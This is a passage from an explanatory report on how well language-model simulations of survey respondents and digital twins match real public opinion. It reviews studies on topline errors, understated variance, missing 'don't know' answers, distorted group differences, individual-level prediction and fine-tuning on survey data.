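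Shifting the results halfway towards a direct estimate of national opinion also helped THESEUS, especially on recent events, which is some evidence that missing information matters there. This does not show that the personas became more realistic, since the correction moved all of them in the same direction.

### Two studies of many issues

With only 16 questions, a few unusual ones can determine the pattern. Two academic studies cover more issues. Neither includes events after the models' training, so they show how large the errors can be without that kind of novelty.

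An unfinished draft by Shor and colleagues covers 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. They chose 2021 so that all their models' training data would extend to that year. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the smallest average error on overall support, 8.2 points, but its error on single issues ranged from 0.4 to 30.4 points. Issues such as abortion, gun control and the border wall had been in the news for years, so very large errors can occur on old questions.

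A strong link between party and opinion helps a model predict opinions only if the model has learned that link correctly. The models relied heavily on party for every issue, but this did not make them accurate within parties. GPT-3.5's average error was 17.6 points for Democrats and 29.5 for Republicans.

Shor and colleagues selected issues that differ in salience (how much public attention they receive), overall support and polarization. This is the variation needed here, but the draft does not break the errors down by any of these properties. The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 the same facts about 200 respondents in 100 different orders, and the highest and lowest estimates of support for a policy differed by 6 to 20 points. Some of the differences between questions in other studies could therefore come from arbitrary choices in the prompt.

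Gong and colleagues tried to predict GPT-4o-mini's errors on 84 policy questions. They measured error by how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. They then fitted a regression to predict this error from the group's traits, details of the prompt and 100 numbers representing the question's meaning. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 53 percent of the variation in error. The errors therefore depend fairly regularly on the subject and the group, although the 53 percent is only a rough figure from a single split of 84 questions.

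The regression does not show which property of a question's subject affects the model's accuracy. Gong and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model did better on abortion and on attitudes to race and gender, but they did not measure novelty, salience or polarization. The number of answer options had no significant effect on accuracy. This result probably differs from the pattern in the THESEUS table because Gong and colleagues' score counts a move from "strongly" to "somewhat" as a small error.

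### An experiment to separate the causes

Novelty is not necessary for a large error, as the 2021 policy questions and the coffee habits show, and Trump Land is good evidence that it is not sufficient either. A weak link between persona and answer is the better general explanation, since strengthening that link reduced the error on the invented drinks. Format also affects the error. Novelty could still add to the error when two questions are equally partisan, but none of these studies tests that. They also cannot separate the effects of salience and polarization, because the two questions that THESEUS predicted best are extreme on both.

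An experiment could vary novelty while keeping the questions and respondents the same. Researchers would further train three copies of one openly available model, the first on news and polls about a recent event, the second on the news alone, and the third on an equal amount of unrelated text. All three would then predict the same survey. The difference in error between the second and third copies would measure the effect of missing news, and the difference between the first and second would measure the effect of missing polls.

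The researchers could vary the link to party by telling a random half of the human respondents which party supports an obscure proposal, and giving the personas the same two versions. The party label should widen the gap between Democrats and Republicans without changing how new the proposal is. The researchers would need to measure salience separately, for example by asking other people beforehand whether they had thought about each issue. Every question would have the same three options, and the prompt would not give an expected rate of "don't know" answers.

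Comparing different kinds of question, such as high-salience and low-salience ones, would require many more than 16 questions. The errors in the THESEUS table have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two kinds at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would need 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3.1² / 2², or about 38, questions of each kind. With eight of each, they could reliably detect only a difference of more than 4 points.

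## Why do simulated answers vary less than real ones?

Simulated answers can match the real average and still vary far less than real people's answers. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found this when they asked GPT-3.5 to rate 16 social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They based their personas on 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies and generated 30 synthetic respondents per person, for about 3.6 million ratings. Each persona included the year, demographic traits, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics.

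The simulation largely ranked the groups in the right order, and every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the human one, though this is a lenient test because one standard deviation was roughly 20 points on this scale. But the simulated ratings varied much less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups. The simulation also exaggerated political hostility. Democratic personas rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, by 10 to 20 points.

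These errors matter to researchers who use simulations to plan real surveys. Bisbee and colleagues calculated how many partisans a survey would need for a 99 percent chance of detecting that people's preference for their own party over the other had grown since 2012. That preference had grown by 7.8 points in the human data, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and by 12.5 points in the simulation, with a standard deviation of 16.1. Based on the simulated figures, the survey would need only 33 people, but based on the human ones, it would need about 300. The required sample is proportional to the square of the standard deviation divided by the square of the change, so the simulation's smaller spread reduces the estimate by a factor of 3.8, and its exaggerated change reduces it by a further factor of 2.6.

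Bisbee and colleagues also fitted the same regressions to both data sets to see how each trait related to the ratings, holding the others constant. About 48 percent of the simulation's coefficients differed significantly from the human ones, and about a third of those had the opposite sign. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. Dropping the demographic traits from the prompt hardly changed the error, but dropping the political ones greatly increased it for politically charged groups such as the parties, Muslims, and gays and lesbians.

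The results also changed with the date. The researchers ran the same prompt in April, June and July 2023, and OpenAI updated the model in late June. In July, the ratings that had been coldest in April were warmer, and the warmest were slightly cooler. A model update can apparently make a simulated public more moderate.

### The problem in newer models

Models newer than GPT-3.5 also give answers that vary less than real ones. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) compared GPT-5.4's answers with those of 2,012 Singaporeans from the World Values Survey. They described each person with 14 demographic traits and generated 30 synthetic copies of each. The questions covered eight possible effects of immigration and whether 19 kinds of behavior, such as divorce or theft, are ever justifiable.

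The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 of a human standard deviation, but the spread was much less accurate. Across the 27 questions, the simulated standard deviation averaged only 24 percent of the real one when the researchers asked the questions in small batches, and 23 percent when they asked them all at once. On eight questions, every synthetic respondent gave the same answer under both methods. All of them said that benefits fraud is never justifiable (1 on a scale from 1 to 10), while the real average was 2.5.

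Sparse personas cannot fully explain this result, because the model could have varied its answers across the 30 copies of each person. Some of the human spread may be noise, such as careless answers, but noise is unlikely to account for three-quarters of it. The model preserved the most spread on homosexuality, about 70 percent in small batches. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model identified this as the one moral question still in dispute in Singapore.

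Pew Research Center found similar problems using digital twins. Its September 2026 study, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), covered topical questions, factual knowledge and expressions of certainty, and compared results across AI models. Pew concluded that synthetic surveys estimate the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. Morris's first study had also found large errors for Black respondents, up to 15 points on disapproval of Trump, compared with an average of about 8 points for the main demographic groups (quoted in FlowingData, *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling*, 2025).

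The near-universal answers in the Pew study suggest that more detailed profiles do not restore the disagreement found among real respondents. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also documents systematic distortions in digital twins.

### One answer from each persona

A model can understate disagreement even when it has accurate information about people. If each of 1,000 personas has a 60 percent chance of answering yes to a question, and the model always gives the likelier answer, all 1,000 will answer yes instead of about 600.

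A persona with a handful of traits stands for many people who share those traits but disagree with one another. If 60 percent of those people would answer yes, then to represent them the model would have to answer yes in 60 percent of separate requests and no in the rest. A persona that always gives the same answer may be realistic as one person, since real people are often consistent, but it doesn't reflect the disagreement within the group.

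Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether models can choose answers with specified probabilities. They asked GPT-4o to choose A with a probability of 70 percent and B with 30 percent, and it chose A in all 200 requests. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B, so it was responding to the instruction but not producing the requested mix. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of requests.

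Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, does not solve this. If g is the gap between the model's scores for its two leading answers and T is the temperature, the odds of the first answer over the second are

P(A) / P(B) = e^(g/T)

On some tests, g was above 14, so at a temperature of 1 the odds were more than a million to one. Getting a 70–30 split from a gap of 14 would take a temperature of 14 / ln(70/30), or about 17. The highest setting available was 2, which would still give odds of about 1,100 to one.

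The same model could state the requested probabilities almost perfectly in a single reply, but the prompt had already given them. The researchers therefore ran a more useful test on 100 opinion questions from Pew surveys, in which GPT-4o had to supply the distribution itself. They measured the error with total variation distance (TV), which is 0 when two distributions match and 1 when they have no answer in common.

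| Method | Total variation distance |
|---|---|
| One answer from each of 100 personas | 0.46 |
| The same, with personas copied from people who answered that question | 0.48 |
| One answer from each persona, with varied wording and option order | 0.36 |
| One request for the whole distribution, without personas | 0.22 |

When the model answered separately for each synthetic respondent, 46 percent of the respondents would have had to change their answer to match the public. Asking the model for the whole distribution of answers cut this to 22 percent. Choosing more realistic personas did not help, so the mix of people was not the main problem. In a smaller test that repeated each request 50 times, 57 percent of persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time.

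Asking for the distribution was also more accurate on the 25 questions that the model described worst, with an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the separate answers. This agrees with Ahnert and colleagues' finding that stated probabilities match groups best. But a description of the whole population contains no individual respondents, so researchers cannot use it to study how one opinion relates to another. They can request a distribution for each persona instead, as Morris and colleagues did with THESEUS.

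Varying the wording and the order of the options is a less demanding compromise when a project needs one answer per persona. At least some of the added variation was informative, since the correlation between the simulated and real gaps between Democrats and Republicans rose from 0.57 to 0.68. An error of 0.36 is still large, though, and Jang and colleagues do not know why reordering the options changes an otherwise very stable answer.

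### How instruction tuning narrows the answers

Instruction tuning appears to cause much of this narrowing. Jang and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned and raw versions of three small, openly available models on five tests like the 70–30 one. With tuning, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen. For a fourth model, OLMo 2, they could test each stage of training. Its error was 0.24 before instruction tuning, then rose at every stage to 0.44.

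Further training alone does not seem to explain why simulated answers vary less. A version of Qwen trained on trillions more words and symbols, mostly without instructions, did about as well as the raw model. The evidence is strongest for small models, because developers rarely release raw versions of their largest ones.

One reason is that training on human approval rewards a model for giving the most popular answer. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer answer A and 40 percent prefer B. A model that always gives A pleases the rater 60 percent of the time. A model that gives A 60 percent of the time and B 40 percent of the time pleases the rater only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), so the training favors always giving A. By contrast, the original training on text heavily penalizes a model for assigning a very low probability to something people actually write, so the model has to give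 minority views some probability.

Rewarding models for answers that people approve of cannot fully explain why simulated answers vary less. Mistral's answers also narrowed, although its developers describe its tuning as imitation of example answers, with no stage that rewards approval. Training on examples that give one good answer per question may have a similar effect.

The effect on accuracy depends on how much people disagree. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 data sets covering opinions, moral dilemmas, economic choices and other behavior, and tested 45 models. Their score compares the model's error with that of a uniform guess, which gives every option the same share:

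S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

P is the human distribution, Q is the model's prediction and U is the uniform guess. A perfect prediction scores 100, and one only as accurate as the uniform guess scores 0. In practice, the researchers averaged the denominator over each data set, because it is zero when people split evenly among the answers. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below 0.

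Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size added about the same number of points. Extra reasoning gave little or no benefit. All of these models are now old, and a current one would probably score higher, since scores also closely tracked performance on a difficult test of general knowledge. But GPT-5.4's results in Singapore are a reason to doubt that newer models' answers vary as much as real ones.

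To separate consensus from disagreement, Hu and colleagues calculated the normalized entropy of the human answers:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

where pᵢ is the share of people giving answer i and k is the number of options. H is 0 when everybody gives the same answer and 1 when people divide equally among the options. The researchers then compared 13 raw models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning improved the score by up to 40 points on questions with strong consensus. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8. Above that, tuning made the predictions worse.

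For a yes–no question, an entropy of 0.8 is a split of about 76 to 24. Many political questions are more divided than that, which puts them in the range where tuning does harm. The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.94, but this comes from averages over groups of questions, so the relationship for single questions must be looser.

Tuning still helped overall. Hu and colleagues estimate that it added 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and subtracted 1.7 points by making the predicted distributions too narrow. They asked the tuned models to state distributions but read the raw models' probabilities directly, so the comparison mixes the effect of tuning with that of the method. The result also suggests that asking a tuned model for a distribution does not fully prevent the narrowing.

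Some views may be missing from simulated answers because developers train models not to express them. Even the best models often predicted answers to questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies less accurately than a uniform guess. The same training could explain why no synthetic Singaporean found theft or benefits fraud even slightly justifiable, although most real Singaporeans also condemn both.

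### Missing "don't know" answers

"Don't know" is especially likely to disappear, because it can be common in a population without being the most likely answer for any one persona. This may be why it never appeared in Morris's simulation of the zoning question, even though 29 percent of real people gave that answer.

In a similar example, the Singaporean survey asked whether immigration offers people from poor countries a better living, and allowed "hard to say" as an answer. Every synthetic respondent agreed. The published average and standard deviation of the human answers imply that about two-thirds agreed, nearly a fifth disagreed and 15 percent found it hard to say.

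These omissions matter little on a settled question. According to FlowingData, only about 3 percent of people in Morris's study answered "don't know" on the familiar questions. The omissions matter much more when people have not formed an opinion. Suppose 60 percent of the public have no view on a new proposal, 24 percent support it and 16 percent oppose it. A simulation that correctly predicts the balance among people with a view, but leaves out "don't know", will show a 60–40 majority in favor. If it also gives the most likely answer for each persona, it may show unanimous support. Neither result shows that most people are undecided.

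Researchers also cannot assume that undecided respondents would split the same way as everyone else if they had to choose. Undecided respondents may know less about the proposal or care about different things, and their eventual view could depend on which arguments they hear.

Asking the model for probabilities lets "don't know" appear even when it isn't the most likely answer, but the model still has to estimate how common it is. Morris and colleagues supplied expected ranges in the THESEUS prompt, which may have produced too many undecided people on deportation. The right rate of "don't know" depends on the question, so a single instruction to say it more often would make results more accurate for some questions and less accurate for others.

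### Spread within groups and differences between them

A simulation can understate disagreement in public opinion without making groups look alike. Pew Research Center found that synthetic respondents exaggerate differences between demographic groups, and it notes in a separate 2026 explainer on polling that simulated answers understate disagreement. By contrast, THESEUS, the simulation by Morris and colleagues, pulled both parties towards an even split.

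These findings are compatible because the spread of a whole population has two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

A simulation can make one part of the variance too small and the other too large. The following table uses invented figures for two groups of equal size answering a yes-or-no question. Each group's variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes.

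| Case | Group A: yes | Group B: yes | Variance within groups | Variance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real: groups lean opposite ways | 60% | 40% | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Simulated: likeliest answer | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Real: groups lean the same way | 90% | 60% | 0.165 | 0.0225 |
| Simulated: likeliest answer | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Real: groups strongly divided | 90% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
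| Simulated: cautious probabilities | 75% | 25% | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |

If a model knows only which group each persona belongs to and always gives the likeliest answer, everyone in a group answers the same way. When 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of an equally large group would say yes, the simulation turns the 20-point difference between them into a 100-point difference. The overall result is still exactly right at 50 percent, and the total variance is also unchanged. When both groups lean the same way, everyone in the simulation gives the same answer, so even a 30-point difference between the groups disappears.

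The last simulation has the opposite problem. The model gives a probability for each answer but underestimates how strongly each group leans. This makes the groups look more alike, and each group look more divided, than they really are.

The conflict between the two studies probably arises partly from this difference in method. THESEUS collected probabilities, which can be too moderate. The near-universal answers in the Pew study are what we would expect if each digital twin gave a single answer. The studies also compared different groups, with Pew looking at demographic groups and Verasight at parties. A model could easily exaggerate the effect of age or race on an opinion while understating the effect of party. The filled-in traits in THESEUS may have further reduced the differences between the parties, because some personas would have received combinations of traits that are rare among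 real partisans.

Bisbee and colleagues' results fit the same explanation. Their simulated answers varied less than real ones overall, but simulated Democrats and Republicans differed more in their feelings about liberals and conservatives than real Democrats and Republicans did.

The direction of the error can also change within a single study. Ratto (2026), in *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada, covering seven areas from health and crime to politics and values. Depending on the topic, the models either understated or exaggerated the differences between groups, and they rarely identified which groups differed most. Using the survey's average for every group was more accurate than using the models' answers for each group, as Doudkin also found for narrower groups.

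The models erased group differences in reports of access to services and other personal experiences, but exaggerated some differences by education, sex and race. The table suggests a possible reason for the erased differences. If most people in every group can get a service, a model that gives the most likely answer will report that everyone can, which hides the worse access of some groups. Errors were larger for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities, groups that policymakers often run surveys specifically to learn about.

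Ratto also found that models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so the errors do not come only from shared features of the method. In SimBench, the five best models all lost accuracy when they had to predict the answers of a specific group instead of the general population. The losses averaged between 1.3 and 4.6 points but reached 9.9 points for groups defined by religious practice. This comparison used questions on which groups differed most, so the losses would probably be smaller on ordinary questions.

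Adding random variation to the answers cannot reliably correct both parts of the spread. If a researcher reversed a random 40 percent of the simulated yes-or-no answers, the 100 and 0 percent in the table's first simulation would become 60 and 40, exactly the real figures. In the second, 100 and 100 percent would become 60 and 60, which would still hide the 30-point difference between the groups and make the topline 15 points too low. Without real answers, the researcher would not know which case applied.

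## Can a model predict one particular person's answers?

A simulation can exactly match the share of a population that gives each answer and still predict the wrong answer for half the people in it. In this invented example, four people answer a yes-or-no question.

| Person | Real answer | Predicted answer | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Right |
| B | Yes | No | Wrong |
| C | No | Yes | Wrong |
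| D | No | No | Right |

Half of the real answers and half of the predicted ones are "yes", so the topline error is zero. The mistakes about B and C cancel out in the total, but the predictions for individual people are no more accurate than a coin toss.

Even a model with perfect information about a group can't identify which members hold the minority view. Predicting the group's most likely answer for everyone gets the most individuals right but leaves out the minority view. Varying the answers at random to match the group's real shares includes that view but gets fewer individuals right. This helps explain why Ahnert and colleagues found that different methods worked best for groups and for individuals.

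To do better, the model needs information that distinguishes one member of the group from another. Digital twins, which Pew Research Center also tested, get this information from the person's earlier answers.

### Two hours with an AI interviewer

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The paper first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and a November 2026 revision repeated the analysis with a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewed each person for about two hours, following an existing script on life history, work, health, money and politics. The participants then answered the core questions of the GSS and a standard personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated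 everything except the interview.

The researchers gave the model the interview transcript, the person's other survey answers, or both, and asked it to answer as that person. They scored it on 150 GSS questions, after removing 27 that nearly repeated a question from the interview. To allow for people's own inconsistency, they also calculated a normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = share of answers the model predicts correctly / share of answers the person repeats two weeks later

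With the interview alone, this ratio is 69.4 / 79.5, or 0.87. (The paper gives 0.88 because it averages each person's ratio.) The last column of the table places each method on a scale where 0 percent is the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer and 100 percent is the participants' own consistency.

| Source of the prediction | Correct answers (%) | Normalized accuracy | Progress from the most common answer (%) |
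|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Five demographic and political traits | 60.4 | 0.76 | 5 |
| Interview | 69.4 | 0.87 | 50 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3 | 0.87 | 50 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8 | 0.92 | 67 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5 | 1 | 100 |

Normalized accuracy is high partly because a rule that gives everyone the same answer to each question already scores 0.75. The last column better shows how much the model learned about individuals. By that measure, the five traits helped very little, but the interview and survey answers helped a lot.

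A person's consistency isn't a strict upper limit on a model's accuracy either. If someone is unsure about a question and says yes 70 percent of the time, their answers on two occasions will match 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 70 percent of the time. Its normalized accuracy would be about 1.2 (0.70 / 0.58), so a score above 1 doesn't mean the model can predict the person's answers better than the person can.

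The GSS has also asked many of the test questions for decades, so the training data probably contain a great deal about who gives which answer. When the model had a person's other survey answers, some of those answers were to closely related questions. To predict a view on sex before marriage, for example, it could use the same person's view on sex between young teenagers. The interviews directly stated the answer to about 10 percent of the questions and implied it for another 31 percent. On the remaining questions, the interview still improved accuracy by about 5 points over the demographic traits, compared with 9 points overall. The 5-point gain is more relevant when a person's record contains nothing about the subject.

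The economic games were harder to predict. In one, the participant decided how much of $5 to give to a stranger. No transcript stated how the person would play, and a model that searched the transcripts for clues found a basis for inferring it in only 5.5 percent of cases. The interview and survey answers didn't improve the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with both, 0.27 with the demographic traits and 0.28 for a rule that predicted the average choice for everyone. A long record of someone's life and opinions therefore doesn't guarantee good predictions about a different kind of decision.

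Three of the researchers have since cofounded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, so they have a commercial interest in the method. They designed the study and collected the data before founding the company.

### New studies with the same people

Toubia, Peng and colleagues at Columbia University built their twins entirely from questionnaires. For *Twin-2K-500*, more than 2,000 Americans answered about 500 questions in four sessions totaling nearly two and a half hours. More than half of the questions measured personality, and the rest covered cognitive ability, economic preferences, demographics, prices and classic experiments on biased judgment. In a first test on withheld answers from this data set, the twins had a normalized accuracy of 88 percent, but the researchers didn't compare them with simulations based on demographics alone.

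*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* made that comparison. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. They preregistered the studies, recording their plans publicly in advance. The 164 outcomes included attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share particular news articles. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1, received its person's whole record and answered the same questions as the person.

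| Information in the persona | Accuracy | Average correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic questions | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 or so questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, with the gap measured as a fraction of the scale's length. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. This is a lenient measure, because even random answers score 0.629. The full record improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did improve the correlation slightly.

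A correlation of 0.20 provides little information about an individual. If answers follow a bell-shaped distribution, the probability that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

For r = 0.20 this is 56 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any set-up was 0.23. Even a weak correlation can help to correct a survey's estimates statistically.

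Correlations were higher for cognitive skills, people's dealings with technology, and social topics such as conflict and personality. They were lower for questions where one answer is more socially acceptable and for politics, even though the models had predicted votes well. One of the political studies asked about people who donate to both parties, and knowing which party someone supports probably helps less with that question than with predicting a vote.

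Noise in the human answers explains only part of the weakness. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that people's inconsistency limits how closely any twin can match them. Researchers can estimate what the correlation would be without noise by dividing the observed correlation by √(a × b), where a is the correlation between a person's answers on two occasions and b is the same for the simulation. In the economic games, the interview-based simulations correlated with people's choices at 0.11. People's choices correlated with their own choices two weeks later at 0.44, and repeated simulations correlated with each other at 0.84. The corrected correlation is 0.11 / √(0.44 × 0.84), or about 0.18, which is still weak.

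### How a high match rate can go with a low correlation

When most people agree, a simulation can match nearly everyone without identifying who disagrees. Suppose 90 of 100 people would answer yes and 10 no. Their twins also give 90 yeses and 10 noes, but only two of the noes belong to people who would really say no. The twins match 84 people, yet the correlation is only

(82 × 2 − 8 × 8) / (90 × 10) = 0.11

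Assigning the 10 noes at random would match 82 people's answers on average. The match rate is high because most people answer "yes", but the correlation is low because the twins barely predict which people answer "no".

The correlation can also rise without accuracy improving. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* gives the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation based on demographics might answer 3 for both, while a twin built from the full record might answer 3 and 5. Both simulations are off by one point for each person, but only the twin puts the two people in the right order. On the actual question, using the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56, while accuracy only rose from 0.89 to 0.91.

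The Columbia correlation is calculated across different people answering the same question. Park and colleagues also report correlations across several questions for the same person, which can be high for reasons unrelated to the individual. In the economic games, simulations based on demographics scored 0.56 on this measure, mostly because they correctly predicted which games lead people to give more money. Within each game, their average correlation across people was only 0.04.

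### Five distortions

The Columbia researchers found five ways in which their twins differed from people. Park and colleagues later checked their own simulations for the same distortions.

| Distortion | Columbia twins | Simulations from interviews and surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Too little individuality | Closer to the model's generic answers than to the person's | Matched the person 73% of the time and the generic answer 64% |
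| Stereotyping | Closer to answers based on demographics than to the person's | Matched the person 73% of the time and the demographic answer 69% |
| Uneven accuracy | Better for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate views | Smaller gaps than with demographics alone |
| Ideological lean | More trusting of people and more favorable to technology | No clear partisan lean, but somewhat more trusting of people |
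| Excess rationality | Too knowledgeable and too logical | No improvement over demographics alone |

The two studies disagree most about the first two distortions. A better model probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because combining interview and survey answers improved GSS accuracy by 12 points over demographics in both versions of the Park study, even though one used GPT-4o and the other used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. The interviews may have helped, but a person's other survey answers worked equally well on the GSS.

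A more likely reason is that the GSS questions were closer to the information in the person's record than the Columbia questions were. Given the interview and survey answers, Park and colleagues' simulations correlated with people's answers at 0.64 on GSS questions with ordered options, but at only 0.11 in the games, which is no better than the Columbia average. The 0.64 comes from a method that usually gives higher values than an ordinary correlation, but this is unlikely to account for such a large difference.

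### Common answers and unusual people

A person's own views also affect how predictable they are. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly. They built personas from 34 background facts and people's answers from before 2023, then predicted the same people's later answers. One test used answers to one-off surveys to predict answers to the panel's regular surveys, and the other did the reverse. Each test covered 500 people.

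On the regular surveys, GPT-5.4 matched 47.8 percent of answers with no information about the person. Background facts raised this to 50.7 percent, and a summary of the person's earlier answers, together with the ones most relevant to each question, raised it to 53.1 percent. Personal information improved the simulated distributions of answers across the population much more, as their average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers fell from 0.53 to 0.31.

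The personas did worst on subjective questions, on questions with varied answers, and for people who answered in unusual ways. They did best on questions where most people gave similar answers and for people whose answers followed common patterns, but in those cases the most common answer is already a good guess. This limits their practical value, because a detailed record would be most useful for someone with unusual views.

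Jia and colleagues also tested whether they could tell in advance which predictions would be right. A statistical model given only the form of the question and the respondent's background judged this correctly 68.5 percent of the time. Adding how varied the human answers were and how typical the respondent was raised this to 75.7 percent. For a new question, researchers would know the form in advance but not how much people disagree. The form also partly reflects chance, since a prediction is more likely to be right by luck when there are only two options.

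### When the persona determines too much

*Answering the persona, not the person* suggests why simulated answers can suit a persona without matching the real person. The researchers created personas for 14,000 people from 28 countries in the European Social Survey. Each persona listed the person's country, nine facts about their circumstances and how much they identified with 21 personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini used these personas to answer 15 questions on subjects such as trust, immigration and religion. The researchers also ran a regression on the real answers to estimate the typical answer for each profile.

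Gemini's answers correlated at 0.59 with the typical answer but at only 0.28 with the real person's answer. For GPT-5-mini, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.26. Most of this drop occurs because the traits predicted only 19.2 percent of the variance in the real answers. A real person's answer therefore correlates with the typical one at √0.192, or 0.44, and a model that always gave the typical answer would do no better. If a model's departures from the typical answer are unrelated to the individual, its correlation with the person's answer should be its correlation with the typical answer multiplied by 0.44. That gives 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, close to the real results.

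The models' answers nonetheless depended more on the traits than real people's answers did. The traits explained variation in Gemini's answers equal to 62 percent of all human variation, compared with 47 percent for GPT-5-mini and 19 percent for real people. The paper calls this over-determination. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for the same persona, its answers varied only 12 percent as much as those of real people with similar traits, so asking again didn't restore the missing individual differences.

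A simulation's consistency is weak evidence that it predicts a person's answers accurately. When Park and colleagues reran their interview-based simulations, the simulations repeated 96 percent of their answers to the General Social Survey. The people themselves repeated 80 percent of theirs after two weeks.

The models also tended to rely on whichever trait was closest in meaning to the question. When the researchers removed the three most influential traits for each question, about half of the explained variation disappeared, and GPT-5-mini relied more on a few of the remaining traits. On a new kind of question, a model might rely on a fact that only sounds relevant. If asked whether someone would welcome delivery robots on their street, for example, it might use their liking for new experiences and miss their dislike of crowded pavements. A stronger model with a fuller record might be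 less prone to this, since both models were built for speed and low cost and these personas contained no earlier answers about closely related issues.

### Which studies tested a new kind of question?

Most of this evidence comes from familiar questions. The European study used standard survey items. Jia and colleagues used one set of surveys to predict answers in another, which fairly tests whether a record is useful on other subjects, but all the questions came from ordinary surveys. Their 2023 cutoff applied only to the personas, since the models came out well after the surveys they had to predict. The GSS test was the most favorable to the simulations because people's records contained many related answers.

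The economic games required a kind of decision that the interviews and surveys hadn't covered. But economists have used these games for decades, so the model almost certainly had information about how people usually play. It still lacked a way to connect a participant's record with that participant's choices.

The Columbia studies come closest to the case of a well-documented person facing a new kind of question. The researchers went back to people whose records they already had, and some studies used previously unpublished material. The average correlation of 0.20 covers both new and established designs, so it doesn't show how much novelty reduced accuracy. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, which reanalyzed data from the Columbia panel, cautions that its results may not extend to genuinely new subjects.

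One comparison in the Columbia studies suggests that the twins do better on familiar experiments. They showed a strong default effect, people's tendency to keep a preselected option, in a classic version of the experiment but failed to reproduce one in a new version. The underlying model may have learned the classic result from published work. With only two experiments, the difference could have another cause, but it is a reason not to treat success on well-known experiments as evidence about new ones.

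None of these studies recorded whether participants had thought about a question before the researchers asked it. When a twin was wrong, the person may have had a settled view that the record didn't reveal, or may have formed a view only when asked.

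## Can more human data repair the predictions?

Verasight mostly tried to improve its simulations by changing the prompt or the personas, and few of these attempts helped much. Researchers can also use real answers more directly, by training a model on people's answers to earlier questions or by asking a small sample of people the new question and using their answers to correct the simulation.

### Training a model on survey answers

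Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen data. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, fine-tuned four openly available models to predict how groups of Americans would answer a question. Each training example paired a question with one of 22 groups, such as people living in the South. The model assigned a probability to each lettered answer, and training adjusted the model to bring those probabilities closer to the group's real answers. The quantity it reduced is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

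D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the group choosing answer i and qᵢ is the model's probability for it. Suppose a group splits 60–40. D is 0.02 if the model predicts 70–30, 0.31 if it predicts 90–10, and infinite if it predicts 100–0. Training therefore strongly discourages a model from ignoring minority views. When the researchers instead trained a model to predict only each group's most common answer, it matched the real distributions much less well.

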